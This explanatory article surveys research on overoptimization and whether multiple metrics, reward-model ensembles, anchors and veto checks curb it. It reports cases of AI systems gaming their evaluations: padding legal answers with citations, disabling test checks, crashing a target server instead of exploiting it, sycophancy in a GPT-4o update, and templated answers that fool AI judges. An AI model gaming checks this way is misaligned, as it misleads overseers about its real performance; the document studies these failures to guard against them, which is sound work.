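# Does reporting many evaluation metrics guard against overoptimization?

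## What is overoptimization, and why might more metrics prevent it?

Overoptimization happens when people optimize a score so hard that it keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. AI developers often face this problem because they train their systems to score well, choose between versions by score and announce new models with tables of scores, yet hardly any quality that matters to users can be measured exactly. Developers commonly try to prevent it by reporting many measures instead of one.

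*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) gives a small and unusually clear example of overoptimization. Sahoo and Shenk further trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The model wrote eight answers to each question, a formula scored them, and the training made the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The formula counted citations, legal jargon and words, and the score did not depend on whether the answer was right. During training, the score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the share of 320 new questions that the model got right fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7%.

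Most of that fall came from missing answers. The prompt required the answer on the last line, but the trained model usually hit the length limit before reaching it. It gave a usable answer to 90% of questions before training and 11% afterwards. When it did answer, its accuracy rose from 56% to 66%, but that difference means little because it rests on only about 35 answers. Sahoo and Shenk cannot yet say whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or ran out of room.

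### Metrics, proxies and gaming

A metric is a rule that turns a system's behaviour into a score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks together with the metric that scores them, such as the 320 legal questions scored by the share answered correctly. A benchmark suite is a group of benchmarks that evaluators run and report together.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the quality they care about. Citations, jargon and length were a crude proxy for good legal reasoning, and accuracy on yes-or-no questions is a better proxy. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) argue in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that every metric is a proxy. One of their examples is a model that seemed to predict strokes from medical records. Its best predictors included colonoscopies and benign breast lumps. This happened because the records showed who had gone to a doctor and received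 a diagnosis, so the model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care.

In AI training, the proxy is often itself a model. Asking people to judge every output would cost too much, so developers train a reward model to predict human preferences and use its scores instead. In a post from the time of GPT-3, OpenAI described the simplest way to optimize against such a model, best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. KL divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, can show how far this moves the system from its starting point. For best-of-n, it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 64 answers gives about 3.2 units. In OpenAI's work on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 units before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need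 about 60,000 samples per question to go as far.

Definitions of overoptimization differ on whether performance must fall or only stop improving. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, apply the word once further optimization is "ineffective or harmful". Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, looks for a stricter sign, a proxy score that rises while independently assessed performance falls, but grants that an exploit can also leave quality unchanged. The wider definition fits the evidence better. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models against reward models and tracked quality with two larger reward models. Quality levelled off without collapsing, and between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy score had no matching gain in quality. Even in Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment,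 only one measure collapsed. Another, which gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, stayed near zero throughout.

Gaming means raising a score by exploiting flaws in the metric, deliberately or not. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of the centre's own evaluations for gaming. In at least 4.8% of the logged runs on one cybersecurity benchmark, the AI system succeeded by crashing the target server with a flood of traffic or a similar attack, when the task was to exploit a particular vulnerability. Other systems passed coding tests by disabling the checks. Best-of-n sampling can game a reward model without anyone intending it, because an answer that the reward model overrates is more likely to get the highest score and be chosen. Gaming can also happen without any change to the model. Wahi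 reports that a revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured, while the system got no more precise at finding defects.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle, known as Goodhart's law, comes from economics. In the early 1970s, central banks began targeting monetary quantities that had moved in step with inflation, and in most cases the relationship broke down. The British economist Charles Goodhart concluded in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

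Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms of overoptimization. The simplest is regressional, which they write as M = G + noise, where M is the metric and G is the goal. Selecting the cases with the highest M favors both high G and lucky noise, so the selected cases are predictably worse than their scores suggest. This happens with every inexact metric. In the extremal form, optimization reaches a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds, much as a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In the causal form, an intervention changes the metric without changing the goal. For example, altering students' grades doesn't teach them anything. In the adversarial form, other people with their own aims adapt to the metric once they know what it is.

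### The case for many metrics

Thomas and Uminsky recommend "a slate of metrics" and advise against reducing it to a single score. They also recommend combining metrics with qualitative accounts and involving the people a system affects, so they do not present the slate as sufficient by itself.

One argument for reporting more metrics is that they cover more of what matters. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, gives the example of a school system that bases half of its results on reading and half on arithmetic. Science, art and physical education then count for nothing, so schools have a reason to cut them. Even a rough measure of these subjects would give schools less reason to do so.

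Another argument is that a trick that games one metric may not work on the next. Thomas and Uminsky quote Likierman, who wrote in a 2009 *Harvard Business Review* article that "it's a lot harder to game several of them at once". The article's example is Clifford Chance, a law firm that stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and used seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. Thomas and Uminsky give no figures on whether gaming at the firm declined, so the example shows only that managers found the advice plausible.

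Wang and colleagues supply firmer evidence that metrics can have different weak points. They built reward models from three families of open language models, then used two with nearly equal accuracy for reinforcement learning, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. They asked the trained systems about some 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that do not exist. Systems trained against the Qwen reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Systems trained against the Llama one did so in only 17% and 30%, but they had begun to leave 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. The systems already invented details in 83% and 95% of cases before this training, so the contrast in fabrication is less dramatic than it sounds. Still, the Qwen reward model gave confident invention a higher score, while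 the Llama one gave it no extra score, at least on the Qwen system's early answers. Neither reward model noticeably penalized a system for adopting a wrong answer that the user had suggested, so adding a second reward model of this kind would not have helped with that failing.

Reporting several metrics can also expose a trade-off that a single metric would hide. Thomas and Uminsky describe how some English hospitals, facing a target for waiting times in emergency departments, cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff. Reporting the number of cancelled operations alongside waiting times would have shown this trade-off. A second source for the same quantity can also reveal a discrepancy. Official figures showed 90% of patients being seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were seen that quickly. In the legal experiment, accuracy alone would have suggested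 that the model had lost its competence, but the answer rate showed that it had mostly stopped answering.

Manheim calls the use of several measures diversification and discusses it alongside three other defences against gaming. Secrecy keeps participants from aiming at the metric, but they tend to work it out over repeated rounds, so Manheim thinks secret metrics work best once. With randomization, participants know the candidate metrics but not their weights, so they gain less from exploiting any one of them. However, randomization also ties rewards less closely to the goal and can feel unfair. With post hoc specification, the evaluator chooses the metric after everyone has acted, so participants cannot game it. This gives the evaluator a great deal of discretion, which Manheim warns can lead to dishonest conduct.

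Manheim does not favour simply adding metrics, either. Someone has to work out how people might game each new metric, and adding metrics achieves little if the same exploit defeats them all. Testing pupils in more subjects, for example, does not stop them from cheating on tests. Manheim and Garrabrant are even more sceptical. They analyse a single metric for simplicity and say in a footnote that using several "follows similar dynamics". They do not argue for this claim there, but if it holds in full, the case for diversification is much weaker than its advocates suppose.

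### Four numbers in one piece of advice

"Use more metrics" can mean different things depending on what the metrics are used for. A developer might measure two hundred things, train the system on five, publish thirty and base the release decision on three. Benchmark suites such as HELM, which scores language models on several metrics at once, increase the number measured and published, whereas the law firm Likierman describes increased the number that employees had a reason to optimize.

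The effect of adding metrics depends on how the developer uses them. Measuring more gives people a chance to notice a fault, if somebody looks. Optimizing for more changes the system, and the added metrics no longer work as independent checks. (A metric that played no part in building or selecting the system is a held-out metric.) Publishing more can let outsiders verify more, and using more in the release decision can let more kinds of faults stop a release.

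All four diverged in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to what it optimized. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before release, OpenAI ran broad automatic evaluations, safety tests, hands-on sessions with expert testers and a trial with a small share of users, but none of its release evaluations tracked sycophancy. When it decided to launch, it gave the favourable numbers more weight than the views of the expert testers, some of whom had said that the model felt slightly off. It also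 had evaluations of hallucination and deception, but used them mostly to follow progress, and their results could not normally block a launch. OpenAI did not proactively announce the update, and its release notes gave too little detail about the changes. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

This explanation of the cause is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the post describes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up signal. But the sequence of decisions is clear enough. Adding a metric to training may have done harm, which one more metric might have prevented if a bad result on it could have stopped the launch.

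### Two threats

So far the danger has been that a system changes to suit its metrics. A report can also change to suit its author while the system stays exactly as it is. Selective reporting means publishing results according to how favourable they are, and the record of AI developers on this point is a subject of its own. The legal model shows how little it takes. Sahoo and Shenk give seven measurements from before and after training:

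| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Accuracy when the model answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Questions answered in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |
| Score for lawyerly appearance (0 to 1) | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Five of the seven metrics went up. Sahoo and Shenk published all seven, but a seller of legal software could report only those five, without misstating any figure, and say that its model had become more accurate when it answered and now gave more citations.

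When a system overfits its metrics, the developer may be the first to be misled, sincerely believing that the system has improved. Picking among results misleads the reader instead, even if the developer knows how well the system performs. An author can do this without bad faith, since a favourable result easily looks like the relevant one. Manheim describes the same problem in companies that in theory promote staff by metrics, but where managers can choose which metrics to apply and use them to justify decisions they made on other grounds.

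Measures that make it harder to tune a system to its metrics can make selective reporting easier, and vice versa. With more metrics, a developer has to tune the system to more tests, but an author also has more results to choose from. Someone who measures twenty things and publishes five has 15,504 possible selections. Secret or late-chosen metrics are hard to train against, but an outsider cannot tell whether the evaluator chose them before or after seeing the scores. Announcing the metrics in advance removes that doubt but lets the developer tune for exactly those metrics. A single fixed score leaves an author nothing to choose from, but it is also the easiest to tune for.

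Two of Manheim's suggestions could partly resolve this conflict. An uninvolved third party could make the late choice of metrics, or a random procedure agreed on beforehand could make it. For example, a developer could publish a pool of metrics, finish training, and only then have an outsider draw the ones that count. Nobody could then tune the system specifically to the drawn metrics or pick metrics to suit the results, though the developer could still tune the system to the whole pool.

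## Why does optimizing several metrics reduce some errors but not others?

Suppose a developer scores legal answers with ten reward models and keeps the answer with the highest average. Only one model overrates Latin phrases, so adding Latin raises the average only slightly. All ten overrate long answers, so padding raises the average as much as it would raise a single model's score. None of their scores depends on whether the cited cases exist, so inventing cases doesn't lower the average. Averaging reduces the error from Latin phrases, but adding an eleventh reward model of the same kind would not fix the errors from length or invented cases.

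### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how far averaging helps with panels of AI judges and reward models. After putting the metrics on a common scale, they write each score as a sum:

score = quality + offset + error

The offset is the same for every answer to a given prompt. For example, a judge that is generous on easy questions raises every candidate's score equally, which doesn't affect which one wins. The error differs from answer to answer, so optimization can exploit it. Afrin and Shihab define the error so that it averages zero over ordinary answers.

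Now take J metrics whose errors all have variance σ², with an average correlation of r between pairs. The variance of their average error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + r(J − 1)/J)

The variance falls to σ²/J if the errors are independent (r = 0), but if they are correlated it never falls below rσ², however many metrics the developer adds. The effective number of metrics is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance, which is J/(1 + (J − 1)r). Ten metrics with r = 0.5 therefore reduce the variance only as much as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones would. Survey statisticians have long made the same correction when they interview several people from one neighbourhood, because neighbours tend to give similar answers.

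| Average correlation of errors | Effective number, 10 metrics | Effective number, 100 metrics | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The correlation in this formula is between errors, and it can differ greatly from the correlation between scores. Two excellent metrics will have highly correlated scores because both follow quality closely. A metric that correlates poorly with the rest may have independent errors, or it may measure quality badly.

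### What a search can exploit

Variance describes the error on a typical answer, and the highest-scoring answer is not typical. Afrin and Shihab therefore study best-of-n sampling, which selects the highest-scoring of K candidates, with the panel's average as the proxy score. Ignoring the offset, they prove that the selected answer's score exceeds its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the error variance of the panel's average and log is the natural logarithm.

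Besides averaging zero, the errors must be sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. Formally, if z is the averaged error on one candidate, the expected value of exp(λz) must be at most exp(λ²v/2) for every λ. The constant v may be larger than the true variance. The exponential of the largest of K errors cannot exceed the sum of all K exponentials, so the expected largest error is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. This is smallest when λ = √(2 log K/v), which gives the bound. The candidates' errors need not be independent.

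For 1,000 candidates, √(2 log K) is about 3.7. The table gives the bound in standard deviations of a single metric's error. It also gives exact averages for a simple case in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and quality has the same variance as one metric's error.

| Metrics averaged | v | Bound on overstatement | Average overstatement, normal case | Average quality of the winner, normal case |
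|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten, r = 0.5 | 0.55 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Ten, r = 0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

The best of the 1,000 candidates would have a quality of about 3.2 on average, so selecting with ten independent metrics comes close to finding it. The overstatement is typically well below its bound. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of candidates, with normal errors, and the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound.

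The bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a modest reduction in variance offsets a lot of extra searching. With a single metric, the bound reaches 3.7 at 1,000 candidates. Reaching 3.7 would take about 285,000 candidates with ten correlated metrics and 10³⁰ with ten independent ones.

These guarantees hold when the candidates come from a fixed distribution. Afrin and Shihab extend them to searches that learn as they go, provided that the errors still average zero and stay sub-Gaussian given the search's history. An optimizer that has learned to exploit the reward models' bias toward length breaks this condition, because it starts producing long answers, whose average error is above zero. Afrin and Shihab therefore do not claim that the result covers a system that keeps changing during training.

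*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system trained to get a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point, and assumes that training finds the best possible solution. If the developer averages n reward models, drawn independently from the same process and correct on average, the system approaches the performance it would have reached with the true reward, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the reward models share a bias, the system converges just as reliably on whatever the biased average favours. The constant in front of 1/√n can also grow exponentially as the penalty weakens, so stronger optimization may require far more reward models than the rate alone suggests.

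### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot reveal errors shared by all the metrics. For example, if all ten metrics give an answer 8 points, the answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and every metric may have overrated it by 3.

The general proof starts with any pattern h that varies from answer to answer and averages zero, such as a bonus for long answers and a deduction for short ones. If we add h to the true quality of each answer and subtract it from every metric's error, all the scores stay the same, and so does every statistic computed from them, including the amount of disagreement. But the error the metrics share changes. Telling the two situations apart requires an outside measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor, or a further assumption about the errors.

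Agreement can even be misleading, because when metrics' errors are more correlated, the metrics agree more but their average is less accurate. In the equal-variance model, the expected disagreement among the metrics is σ²(1 − r)(J − 1)/J. For ten metrics, raising the correlation of their errors from 0 to 0.9 cuts disagreement from 0.9σ² to 0.09σ², while the error variance of the average rises from 0.1σ² to 0.91σ². Disagreement is still useful for showing how much the metrics' individual errors differ, but those are largely the errors that averaging removes anyway.

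An anchor, such as an exact answer key, an expert's judgement or a held-out metric, can have errors of its own. When an evaluator subtracts an imperfect anchor from every score, the anchor's error enters all the differences and looks like an error that the metrics share. Suppose ten metrics have independent errors of variance 1, and the anchor's error also has variance 1. The metrics' errors will then seem to have a correlation of 0.5, and the ten metrics will seem equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, but they used another learned judge as the anchor, so some of the apparent sharing may have come from that judge's errors.

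Two anchors with independent errors would solve this, because the anchors' errors cancel on average when the evaluator compares the differences from one anchor with the differences from the other. Such anchors are hard to find. Two held-out judges that Afrin and Shihab compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they did not rank answers similarly on the open-ended prompts. They also derived a guarantee that uses two anchors, but it was too loose to be informative with 80 pairs of answers. They estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

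Even so, there is a quantitative reason to keep some metrics out of the average. With r = 0.5, adding an eleventh metric of the same kind raises the effective number only from 1.82 to 1.83. A metric with independent errors, held back as an anchor, could reveal the shared half of the error that averaging can't remove.

### Rare but very large errors

The square-root bound depends on large errors being rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examine what happens when large errors are more common. Like Manheim and Garrabrant, they write the metric as the goal plus an error, and they assume the goal and error are independent. They then select the cases that score above a threshold and track how the average value of the goal among them changes as the threshold rises.

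When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the goal keeps improving, although its correlation with the metric among the remaining cases slowly falls to zero. When the error follows an exponential distribution and the goal is confined between 0 and 1, the goal rises and then levels off. When the error follows a power law, so that huge errors are much more common, the goal rises at first and then falls back to the average of the unselected cases. By then, a high score reflects only a huge error in the metric. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it a weak Goodhart's law when further optimization is useless and a strong one when it does harm.

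A heavy tail also makes the largest error grow faster as the number of candidates increases. If the density of the error falls as x^−3.5, an exponent that El-Mhamdi and Hoang use in their examples, the largest of K independent errors grows roughly as K^0.4. Going from 1,000 candidates to a million then multiplies the largest error by about 16, while the sub-Gaussian bound would grow by a factor of only 1.4.

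El-Mhamdi and Hoang observe that averaging several independent metrics reduces the variance of the error, but leaves its tail as heavy as that of the heaviest-tailed metric. If scores normally lie between 0 and 10, and a bug makes one of ten metrics award 1,000 points to a rare kind of output, the mean for that output rises by about 100, while the median hardly changes. A large enough search using the mean will therefore find that output and choose it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest borrowing methods like the median from robust statistics, though they leave the details as an open problem. The median would still fail if most of the metrics had the same bug.

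Overoptimization can be worse when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the goal, but optimizing the metric still drives the expected goal towards minus infinity. The error's tail is heaviest where the outcome is worst, so the most extreme scores come from terrible outcomes. In a follow-up, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) find that dependence does less damage when the goal and the error are jointly normal. The goal then keeps rising as long as it varies more than the error does. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to come with poor outcomes, and optimization drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail alone isn't a safe way to choose which metric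 to trust. Majka and El-Mhamdi think that combining metrics could be key to reducing the problem, but leave this to future work.

### Qualities that no metric covers

Each metric discussed so far measures the whole goal, but imperfectly. Often, however, every metric omits the same part of the goal, as with the invented court cases. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the classic economic analysis of this problem, starts with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to drill the skills on the test.

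In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks at some personal cost. The employer sees noisy signals of performance on some of them and pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each unit of signal. Suppose that tests measure basic skills and nothing measures higher-order thinking, although teachers do some work on it without being paid extra. If the employer can ignore noise and risk, the best rate for basic skills is

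B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of effort on thinking that each extra unit of effort on basic skills crowds out. C₁₂ is the rate at which work on one task makes work on the other harder, and C₂₂ is the rate at which work on thinking makes further work on thinking harder. If both kinds of effort are worth 1 and each unit of effort on basic skills crowds out half a unit on thinking, the best rate is 0.5. If it crowds out a full unit, the best rate is zero, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. But if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should reward test scores more strongly than the value of basic skills alone would justify. Noise in the test and a teacher's dislike of risk lower the best rate further.

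Holmstrom and Milgrom also give conditions under which an employer should pay no bonus at all. Their example is a building contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose attention to detail cannot. They assume that the contractor can shift effort freely between the two, that the job is worthless with no attention to detail, and that the contractor will do some work for a fixed wage and divide it as the client asks. Under these assumptions, any bonus for finishing on time draws all the effort away from detail, so a fixed wage is best. Adding bonuses for other measurable aspects of the job would not help, since the contractor would still have no reason to attend to detail.

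*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this model to AI training and concludes that reward hacking is a "structural inevitability" whenever the true goal has more dimensions than the evaluation. The amount of harm depends on whether improving the measured qualities draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. Training that improves a model's reasoning may improve many qualities of both kinds, just as teaching basic skills can also help students think.

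In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the case in which qualities do compete. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, all of which draw on limited resources, and a machine maximizes a proxy that includes only some of them. If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

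The harm from omitting attributes from the metrics depends on how low those attributes can fall. In one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples, a recommendation system has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, fully optimizing one attribute gives a total value of 10. Optimizing the sum of two gives 14.1, of three 17.3 and of all four 20. Each added metric raises total value, and even an incomplete set does better than leaving every attribute at zero.

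However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be unlimited under other conditions. Value and resource use must both rise with every attribute, the proxy must stay fixed, and the machine must maximize it fully. States far enough from the current one must be either infeasible or below any given level of value. (Formally, the set of feasible states above each level of value is compact.) Finally, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Suppose total value is the sum of four attributes, which start at zero, and the sum of their exponentials cannot exceed 4. A machine that maximizes the first three will push the fourth down as far as it can, because each reduction frees a small amount of resources. If the floor is −10, the other three rise to only about 0.29 each, and total value falls from 0 to about −9.1. If the floor is −1,000, total value falls to about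 −999, so measuring three of the four attributes does not limit the loss.

Few real systems optimize anything this completely. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations of small decision problems with randomly generated goals and proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The proxies were not built by leaving out attributes, so this result does not directly test Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, but it suggests that such declines under optimization are common but not universal.

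Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that updating the proxy can achieve more than enlarging it. At any moment, some attributes add more value per unit of resources than others. If the machine wastes nothing, a proxy made of the attributes that add the most leads to real improvement for a while, and then the person has to choose again. If the machine can also hold all the other attributes constant, the person needs only two attributes at a time, the ones that add the most and the least, and repeated updating leads to the best possible state. But someone must keep track of how much every attribute matters, including those outside the proxy, and keeping the unmentioned attributes constant is an unsolved problem.

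### When another metric helps

Whether adding a metric reduces error depends on how large the new metric's error is and how strongly it correlates with the old metric's error. Suppose a developer averages the two metrics with equal weight. Let s be the standard deviation of the new metric's error divided by that of the old metric's error, and let r be the correlation between the two errors. The average is more accurate than the old metric alone if s² + 2rs is less than 3. If the errors are independent, the new metric can be up to 1.7 times as noisy as the old one and still help. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 1.3, and with perfectly correlated errors the new metric must be less noisy than the old one. Giving the noisier metric less weight relaxes these limits.

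A new metric helps with missing qualities if it responds to one that the others neglect, even if it also responds to other qualities. Suppose two qualities matter equally, but an existing metric gives two points for each unit of the first and one point for each unit of the second, so optimizing it favours the first. A new metric with the weights reversed is just as distorted, but the sum of the two metrics gives three points for each unit of either quality and so rewards both equally. *Aggregating Performance Measures in Multi-Task Agencies* proves more generally that, in employment contracts, enough informative measures can remove the distortion of effort if they are suitably combined. However, an employer should want this only if the same combination also gives the most precise evaluation. And if no metric responds to a quality, no weighting of the metrics can reward it.

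Some metrics work better as a veto than as part of an average. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) considers AI agents whose reports on their own work face several checks, any one of which can expose a false claim. If each of K independent checks catches a false claim with probability s, and getting caught makes the claim unprofitable, then the share of claims that can be profitably false is at most (1 − s)^K. Ten checks that each catch only 30% of false claims bring this below 3%. If the scores were averaged instead, nine high scores could outweigh the low score from the one check that caught the false claim. The result depends heavily on independence. If no check can detect a tenth of false claims, adding checks cannot bring the share that escape below a tenth. A veto also increases false alarms. Ten independent checks that each wrongly flag 5% of honest claims would together flag 40%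 of them.

The number of metrics needed may also grow faster than people can build them. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* argues that as an AI system gains tools, the number of qualities that matter grows with the number of tool combinations, while evaluation effort grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so the share of qualities that the metrics cover would shrink towards zero. The paper assumes this growth in qualities, which is probably too pessimistic where most combinations raise no new problem or where one metric, such as whether the whole task succeeded, can detect problems from many combinations.

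## What happened when AI systems were optimized against several metrics?

To test whether several metrics protect against overoptimization better than one, experimenters need a measure of quality that is not used in the optimization. They have used larger reward models, stronger AI judges, answer keys and human raters. In most of these tests, combining metrics reduced overoptimization, but it did not stop systems from exploiting errors that the metrics shared.

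### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the first such study on language models trained from human-style preferences. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges to label pairs of answers, then trained five much smaller reward models on the labels. The five had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Finally, they optimized a language model against the five reward models and measured the result with the large one.

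They combined the five scores in three ways. The first rule took the mean, the worst-case rule took the lowest score, and the third subtracted a multiple of the variance from the mean, so that disagreement among the scores lowered the result. The table applies these rules to three invented answers, using a multiple of 0.5, which worked best in the best-of-n tests.

| Scores from five reward models | True quality | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus half the variance |
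|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5, 6.5, 6.5, 6.5, 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 11 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 11, 11, 11, 11, 11 | 6 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

One faulty reward model is enough to wrongly rank the second answer above the first when scores are averaged, but not under the other two rules. When all five models overrate an answer equally, as in the last row, it ranks highest under all three rules.

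With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers and clean labels, all three rules prevented overoptimization and improved final quality by up to about 30% over a single reward model. With noisy labels, the gain reached about 75%, but quality eventually declined under the mean, though not under the two cautious rules. Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced the decline but removed it only when Coste and colleagues also penalized the system for moving away from its starting point. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough with these rules, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced its performance considerably.

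This experiment could detect only some errors, because the large reward model provided both the labels and the final scores. If it scored long answers too highly, the five small models would learn to do the same, and longer answers would look like an improvement.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied such shared errors and found that optimizing against one reward model did not necessarily raise the score from another trained on the same data. Ensembles reduced the problem, and those with members from separate pretraining runs generalized better than those with members that differed only in fine-tuning seed, as in the earlier study. But several kinds of reward hacking persisted even with the more varied ensembles, because all the members made similar errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' convergence result predicts this "herding" when reward models share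 a bias.

### Better scores or better answers?

Afrin and Shihab measured separately how much a panel of reward models reduces the inflation of the winning score and how much it improves the winning answer. In one audit, two small language models each wrote 32 answers per prompt, and a held-out reward model from another family served as the measure of quality. Going from one reward model to a panel of four reduced the inflation of the chosen answer's score by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other. It reduced the gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best one available by only 10% and 16%.

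A second audit replaced the learned judge with an answer key. It used GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, and a generator that answered correctly only about 3% of the time. For 37% of the 120 test questions, at least one of the 32 answers was right, so a perfect selector would have scored 37%.

| Selection rule | Questions with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 7.5% |
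| Mean of five | 10.0% |
| Worst case of five | 10.8% |
| Mean of five with a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |

The last two rules and the mean differ by a single question. The mean of five reward models chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model did, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The cautious rules may have an advantage only when many more answers are sampled, since Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 and this audit sampled only 32. Either way, a panel can make the reported score considerably more accurate and still miss most of the available improvement.

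### Four evaluators approve the same wrong answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base using a language model as the evaluator. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" At first, Qwen3-4B-Base served as its own evaluator. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a system trained with the true answers. When training went on much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions filled up with stock phrases asserting that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer over and over.

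Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the system itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The system had learned to use templates that most evaluators rewarded even when the answer was wrong.

This result is more informative because the reward is a mean of logarithms, which falls sharply when even one evaluator firmly objects. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is −1.16, lower than the −0.69 from all four giving it 50%. One firm objection could therefore outweigh three approvals. The collapse suggests that firm objections had become rare.

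A little outside information helped more than the three extra evaluators. Rentschler and Roberts went back to using the system as its own evaluator, but showed it the true answer to a fraction of the training questions. Accuracy stayed stable when that fraction was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%. They tested this on problems whose answer is a single checkable number, and it may work less well where even a few reliable answers are hard to obtain.

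### Hiding some of the criteria

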